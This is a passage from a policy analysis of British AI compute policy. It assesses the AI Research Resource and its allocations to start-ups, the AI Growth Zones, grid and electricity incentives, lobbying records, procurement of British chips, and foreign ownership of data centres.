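These answers are encouraging, but they come from people who received free compute and may want more. "Innovations, products or services" is also a broad category that could include anything from a drug candidate to a better way of labelling images. Still, three-fifths of users reported no innovation, which suggests that people weren't simply ticking every box. Many projects had also barely finished, and research takes time to produce results.

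It is harder to establish what would have happened without the AIRR, which is also a problem for the estimate of £6 in returns for every £1. Olson cites a May 2026 survey in which 87 per cent of Isambard-AI's users said they couldn't otherwise have done their work. Some of them surely couldn't, but a survey of successful applicants can't show how many would have found another way.

The open access call allows a better test, perhaps by accident, because some middle-tier applicants will get compute and others of similar quality won't, partly by chance. The government could follow both groups for a few years and compare their papers, products and funding, which would give it much stronger evidence than a survey. The groups might be small, but the main work would be keeping in touch with the applicants it turned down.

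Contracts Finder (2025), the government's procurement website, lists a £214,422.50 contract under which DSIT hired London Economics to develop a way of measuring the benefits of AI compute. This one firm now has a large part in deciding both how well the AIRR has done and how to measure its benefits, although it is normal for a department to pay for studies of its own programmes.

London Economics found that capacity was sufficient to meet demand during the period it studied. But it warned that, as the unit and others allocated more time, "demand indicators are starting to already appear constrained by system capacity".

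### Chosen companies or more researchers

The unit argues that concentrating compute can change what a company is able to attempt. In *We're DOUBLING Compute Access*, it called compute one of the most powerful forms of support a government can give without buying shares. Hazell adds that start-ups can get access to Isambard-AI when they couldn't afford the big cloud companies' prices.

Cosine is probably the best example. It is using its award to train Lumen Sovereign, a coding model that banks and defence companies could run on their own servers. Lloyds, NatWest, BT and BAE Systems are among the companies helping to shape it. After the American export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026, a British bank might reasonably want a fallback. A few hundred thousand GPU hours spread over dozens of small projects would not have produced such a model.

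Other early results are harder to assess. Hazell reports that Doubleword runs inference on Isambard-AI at 90 to 95 per cent lower cost than other leading providers. But Doubleword gets the chips free, and Hazell doesn't explain whether the comparison includes a fair price for them. Hazell's centre runs Isambard-AI, so this is not an independent test.

Concentrating compute on some users leaves less for others. Isambard-AI did not grow when the unit's compute doubled. On the 10 per cent assumption, another 4.8 million GPU hours a year went to start-ups, enough for 95 of the smallest projects in the open access call or 477 full Gateway awards. Because the machine is more than 90 per cent full, most of those hours must come from other users. Technopolis also found that demand will probably be "distributed, not concentrated in a small number of domains", which weakens the case for a policy of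 big bets, although the many fields that need compute may not need equal amounts.

More capacity would make the choice easier. Sovereign AI promised £250 million of cloud credits from later in 2026 (*Investment beyond the cash*, 2026). At £4.20 per GPU hour, that would buy about 60 million hours, more than Isambard-AI can supply in a year. But the AIRR's own cloud service is still at the planning stage.

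The Tony Blair Institute's *A New National Purpose* called the AIRR's expansion and the unit's creation "huge opportunities for UK science", but said their impact would depend partly on the wider research system.

The unit's choices are difficult to judge from outside. Its four criteria are sensible, but almost any good AI company could claim to meet them, and the government hasn't explained how the unit weighed them. The 2025 pilot had an independent panel, but the April announcement doesn't mention one. The government also leaves out the number of hours each winner received, which is roughly like announcing a grant without the amount. Some secrecy is reasonable because applicants share commercial plans and a public rejection could hurt a young company, but neither reason explains leaving out the hours.

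For now, the products will have to serve as evidence. Hazell wrote in June that Cosine aimed to deliver its model in late 2026. By December, Olson reported, Cosine planned to offer it to customers early in 2027.

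## AI Growth Zones and the planned market for British hardware

A start-up that outgrows its free computing time on Isambard-AI will have to rent chips, and the government wants much of that supply to come from AI Growth Zones. The zones are not part of the AIRR, and the private companies that build data centres in them choose their own chips, customers and prices.

DSIT forecast at least 6 gigawatts (GW) of AI data centres by 2030, three times the capacity of all UK data centres in 2025. It wanted each of the main zones to serve at least 500 megawatts (MW) of demand by 2030, and at least one to exceed 1 GW. A 500 MW zone would use about fifty times as much power as Isambard-AI and Dawn together.

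Ministers have designated five zones. If four of them reached 500 MW and the fifth reached 1 GW, they would supply 3 GW, half of the 6 GW that DSIT forecast. *Data centres*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026), puts the country's existing capacity at about 2 GW. Even if all of that could run AI, Britain would need another 1 GW from outside the zones, and DSIT thought most existing sites were unsuited to AI. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty, Security, Scale* (2025) judged that Britain was unlikely to reach 6 GW by 2030 at the pace of construction at the time.

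### What designation changes

A site should ideally have sympathetic planners and access to at least 500 MW of power, according to Computer Weekly. The law firm Travers Smith's *Planning Data Centres in the UK* says central government, local authorities and industry choose the sites together. Each zone then gets an account manager and a taskforce to sort out problems between the developer, the utilities and officials.

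The most valuable help is with the electricity grid. DSIT's *Delivering AI Growth Zones* (2025) called slow connections the biggest obstacle to the programme. Speculative projects fill the queue, so a developer with land and money can wait years for power. DSIT proposed to give zones priority for capacity that other projects give up, and to reserve capacity for them at particular points on the grid. It also wanted to let developers build their own high-voltage lines and substations where that would be quicker. It estimated that these measures together could bring power to a site up to five years sooner.

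Much of this had not yet been implemented in the second half of 2026. A&O Shearman's *Connecting data centres to the power grid* describes a consultation that the energy regulator Ofgem opened in July on how to separate viable projects from speculative ones. The law firm Burges Salmon points out that ministers, rather than regulators, will decide which projects are strategic enough to get priority. That should make decisions quicker, but it also gives developers a strong reason to lobby ministers.

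Some zones will also get cheaper electricity. Scottish wind farms sometimes generate more power than the grid can carry south, and a data centre nearby can use some of it. From April 2027, if the legislation is ready, DSIT plans discounts of up to £24 per megawatt-hour in Scotland, £16 in Cumbria and £14 in the North East. It estimated that a 500 MW data centre could save up to £80 million a year, which at the Scottish rate implies running at about three-quarters of full power on average. The same data centre would save about £47 million in the North East and nothing in Oxfordshire or Wales. DSIT promised that other customers would not pay for the discount. But the saving to the grid may be smaller than the discount, because a data centre also runs on still days, when it adds to demand without using surplus wind.

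The planning help applies mostly in England. It includes national policy in favour of data centres, a £4.5 million team of planning experts, and powers for ministers to protect land or take over decisions from councils. English councils will keep all the growth in business rates from their zones for 25 years, which DSIT valued at £5 million to £10 million a year for each completed site. Every zone can initially receive up to £5 million for local skills, start-ups and the use of AI.

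The government has since offered some of the same help more widely. HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026), published with the Budget on 28 October, sets five tests covering energy bills, local investment, the environment, jobs and security. The covenant is voluntary, but "strategic" data centres that pass the tests can get faster grid connections. Clark and colleagues explain that "exceptionally strategic" ones can run generators such as gas turbines while they wait for a connection.

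Kat Jones of Action to Protect Rural Scotland called the covenant "completely lacking in teeth" (Alexander, 2026). This is probably too harsh, because a developer facing years in a queue has a strong reason to meet the tests, provided ministers actually refuse help to those who fail.

### The zones in autumn 2026

The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026) progress summary listed the five zones in January, and there were still five in late November. Senedd Research's *Data centres in Wales* gives planned power for individual Welsh projects but does not match them to zones. *Zoned by the Applicants* (EuropeanPowell, 2026) lists Bridgend and Anglesey among the council areas affected by the zones, so the table assumes that the large projects there are part of those zones. The table gives power only for particular projects, because every zone is supposed to support more than 500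 MW eventually.

| Zone | Developer | Planned power | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxfordshire (Culham) | A private partner of the UK Atomic Energy Authority | – | Announced |
| North East | QTS, at Blyth | – | Permitted, with ten data centres approved in March 2025 |
| South Wales | Vantage, at Bridgend | About 600 MW | Announced |
| North Wales | – | 349 MW on Anglesey | Announced |
| Lanarkshire | DataVita | – | One data centre operating; its expansion and a second under way |

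The Anglesey project alone would fall well short of 500 MW, so the North Wales zone needs at least one more large development.

The clearest evidence of building work is in Lanarkshire. Ministers designated the area an AI Growth Zone on 29 January 2026, in the UK Parliament's *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone Designation and Delivery Update* (2026). DataVita already had a data centre there, DV1. In August, five lenders agreed to provide £300 million to expand DV1 and build a second data centre, according to the Cabinet Office's *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone secures £300 million investment* (2026). The National Wealth Fund, a state-owned investor, guaranteed £202 million.

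A guarantee normally costs the taxpayer nothing unless the borrower fails to repay. It makes lenders more willing to finance a new kind of building, but leaves the public with much of the risk and DataVita's owners with most of the profit. The £300 million is less than 4 per cent of the more than £8 billion of private investment that the Scottish government expects in the zone.

Planning is devolved and the business-rates scheme covers only England, so Lanarkshire relies mainly on help with the grid, the Scottish electricity discount, public finance and the local fund. The discount had not started when the lenders committed their money, but they may have counted on it.

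DataVita's managing director, Danny Quinn, said that work was well advanced and "every megawatt is contracted". If he meant that customers had already taken all the capacity, this is good for the lenders but leaves little for British start-ups to rent.

### The figures behind the announcements

Investment announcements make the zones look further along than they are. In September 2025 the government said the North East zone was set to attract up to £20 billion, but no investor had committed that amount. EuropeanPowell reports that DSIT, replying to a freedom of information request from the anti-corruption charity Spotlight on Corruption, said the figure was an estimate of the extra investment needed to use the site's electricity supply.

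Ten data centres there had received planning permission six months before the zone existed, and there were no plans for more. EuropeanPowell concludes that the government simply renamed an existing project. This goes a little too far, because a data centre also needs a grid connection to run, and designation may help it get one. But the government can't reasonably credit the zone with all of the investment.

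The UK government counted £68 billion of investment pledged between January 2025 and January 2026. It isn't clear whether this includes the £20 billion. If it does, about 29 per cent of the total was an estimate rather than a pledge.

The job figures have a similar problem. DSIT took its estimate of 5,000 jobs in the North East from the developer, reused it for South Wales, then scaled it down to get 3,400 for Lanarkshire. The Cabinet Office was still using the Lanarkshire figure in August. A minister later put direct jobs in the North East at 1,600, of which 1,200 were in construction. That leaves 400 permanent jobs, or about 40 per data centre. Clark and colleagues also give 400 for the Blyth campus.

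Spotlight on Corruption's *Zoned Out*, published on 27 October 2026, examined who met ministers and the most senior officials about data centres between July 2024 and June 2026. Businesses and their trade associations accounted for 84 per cent of ministers' meetings with outside groups. EuropeanPowell, who advised on the study, says 79.3 per cent of the organisations in those meetings were businesses. The 137 businesses that met ministers made 242 appearances in all, so this second percentage seems to count appearances rather than separate organisations.

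A high share for business is unsurprising when ministers are trying to persuade companies to spend billions. The study would be more informative if it compared data centres with projects such as wind farms or railways. Its findings about who was absent are more worrying. Ministers met two community groups, both after deciding to designate their areas, and neither ministers nor the most senior officials met any environmental charity. Half of the ten affected councils and devolved governments had no contact with DSIT's ministers or top officials before designation, apart from their formal applications. Travers Smith's description of a partnership with local authorities therefore seems generous.

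The count of meetings probably understates companies' access because Matt Clifford, who wrote the action plan, and Varun Chandra, the prime minister's business adviser, did not appear in the published records. It also leaves out junior officials, who might have met environmental groups.

The government says it did engage with environmental organisations. *The Government Claims It Consulted Green Groups on Data Centres* (Smoke, 2026) found no evidence of this. Meetings with junior officials could explain the difference, but the government could settle the matter by naming the organisations.

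Ministers have not accepted Spotlight on Corruption's call for a pause. Chen (2026) reports in *UK has no plans to slow down AI data center construction* that the growth minister said in November that data centres would continue as "essential infrastructure". The covenant promises communities a meaningful say in how developers design and share out local benefits, but not in whether they host a data centre.

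### Does anyone else get a share?

DSIT's 2025 paper on the zones offers developers substantial benefits but does not require them to reserve computing capacity for the unit, researchers or public services in return. Ministers could still agree such terms at an individual site, but there is no public sign that they have. Without such terms, a university in Newcastle would get no more access to a data centre in Blyth than any other customer.

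Culham is the most likely place for an exception. The UK Atomic Energy Authority, which researches fusion power, has its headquarters there. The response to the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* made the zone conditional on a partnership that would benefit the authority's fusion work, and a partner could provide some of that benefit as computing time.

Sunrise, a supercomputer for fusion research, may be a public machine inside the Culham growth zone, but its location is not confirmed here. Even if it is inside the zone, that would not make the zone part of the AIRR or give the unit's start-ups a claim on a private data centre next door.

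### From public test machines to private data centres

Under the roadmap, British chip designers would prove their products on public machines, then sell them to the zones. This plan depends on buyers testing new designs fairly. UKRI would build a library of realistic test programs so that public buyers don't reject an unusual chip merely because their usual tests suit existing chips.

The unit's investments fit the early part of this plan. Callosum's software could let a data centre add British chips without replacing everything else. Fractile designs chips to run AI models faster and more cheaply. Its November funding round valued the company at more than £5 billion, according to the Cabinet Office, so the unit's usual maximum investment of £10 million would buy less than 0.2 per cent of it.

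The government's 2026 AI Hardware Plan involves much larger sums. Computer Weekly's *Starmer announces sovereign compute strategy amid £1.1bn chip investment* (2026) reported £1.1 billion for the chip industry in June. That total may include the £750 million for the mixed-chip supercomputer, so adding the two could count some money twice.

The table separates what ministers have announced from what they have committed through contracts or investments.

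| Step | Announced | Committed by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unit's investment in Callosum | First stake, April | Shares bought |
| Unit's investment in Fractile | Part of a round of over £500 million | Investment announced |
| Advance purchase of inference chips | £150 million | £146.8 million in contracts with Fractile, OLIX and Lumai |
| Unit's procurement scheme, including work on compute efficiency | £180 million | £5.1 million in two contracts, one with Doubleword |
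| AIRR Foundry for testing British hardware | £9.8 million | No contract announced |
| Wider chip package | £1.1 billion | No separate total published |

Even the committed sums have not all been spent, because under an advance market commitment the government would normally pay much of the money as the company delivers. The state is now both an investor in Fractile and its customer.

These contracts supply the public supercomputer, and there is no announced order of British chips for any growth zone. The final step in DSIT's plan is the hardest for ministers to bring about, because a developer provides the building, power and cooling, but its customers often choose the chips. Those customers will want hardware that already runs their software and that they can buy by the thousand. A successful test at Durham would help a British supplier, but it wouldn't guarantee software compatibility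 or supply at that scale.

The covenant gives ministers some influence. Its fourth test asks data centres to prioritise British suppliers and make a "meaningful contribution" to developing and deploying British AI hardware. That could mean anything from a single rack of Fractile's chips to a whole hall of them. A required share of spending would be clearer, but it would be hard to enforce until British companies have enough chips to sell.

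### Foreign owners on British soil

QTS and Vantage are American companies, and the roadmap's definition of sovereignty leaves open whether the zones' foreign-owned data centres count as sovereign just because they are in Britain.

HM Treasury makes a good case that location matters. The NHS, the armed forces and other essential services will increasingly depend on AI, and Britain can't count on buying capacity abroad during a global shortage. A data centre in Bridgend is subject to British law, keeps working if an undersea cable fails, and can't leave the country if its owner changes plans. The government would also struggle to fund several gigawatts itself. In January 2026 Liz Kendall argued that Britain shouldn't try to outrun the US or China, according to The Stack's *Gov AI action plan turns one, what have they done so far?* Because public money is limited, it makes sense for the government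 to let foreign companies pay for the buildings and to spend its own money on the few things Britain most needs to control.

The objection is that hosting a machine does not give a country control over it. An American owner can give all the machine's capacity to American customers. American law can require the owner to hand over data it holds in Britain, and the US government could order it to stop serving a particular customer. Britain would have supplied the land, scarce grid capacity and perhaps some of the finance without getting any right to use the chips.

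British ownership would solve only part of this. DataVita could refuse an order from Washington more easily than Vantage could, but it would still depend on imported chips. Fractile might eventually reduce that dependence, though its investors include CapitalG, which belongs to Google's parent company.

Locating data centres in Britain protects the country well against a broken cable and fairly well against a shortage of data centres abroad, but much less against a foreign government that gives orders to the owner. The British government could reduce that last risk without buying data centres by asking for the right to buy some of a site's capacity in an emergency, in return for priority on the grid. It would have to ask before granting the connection, while the developer still needed its help.
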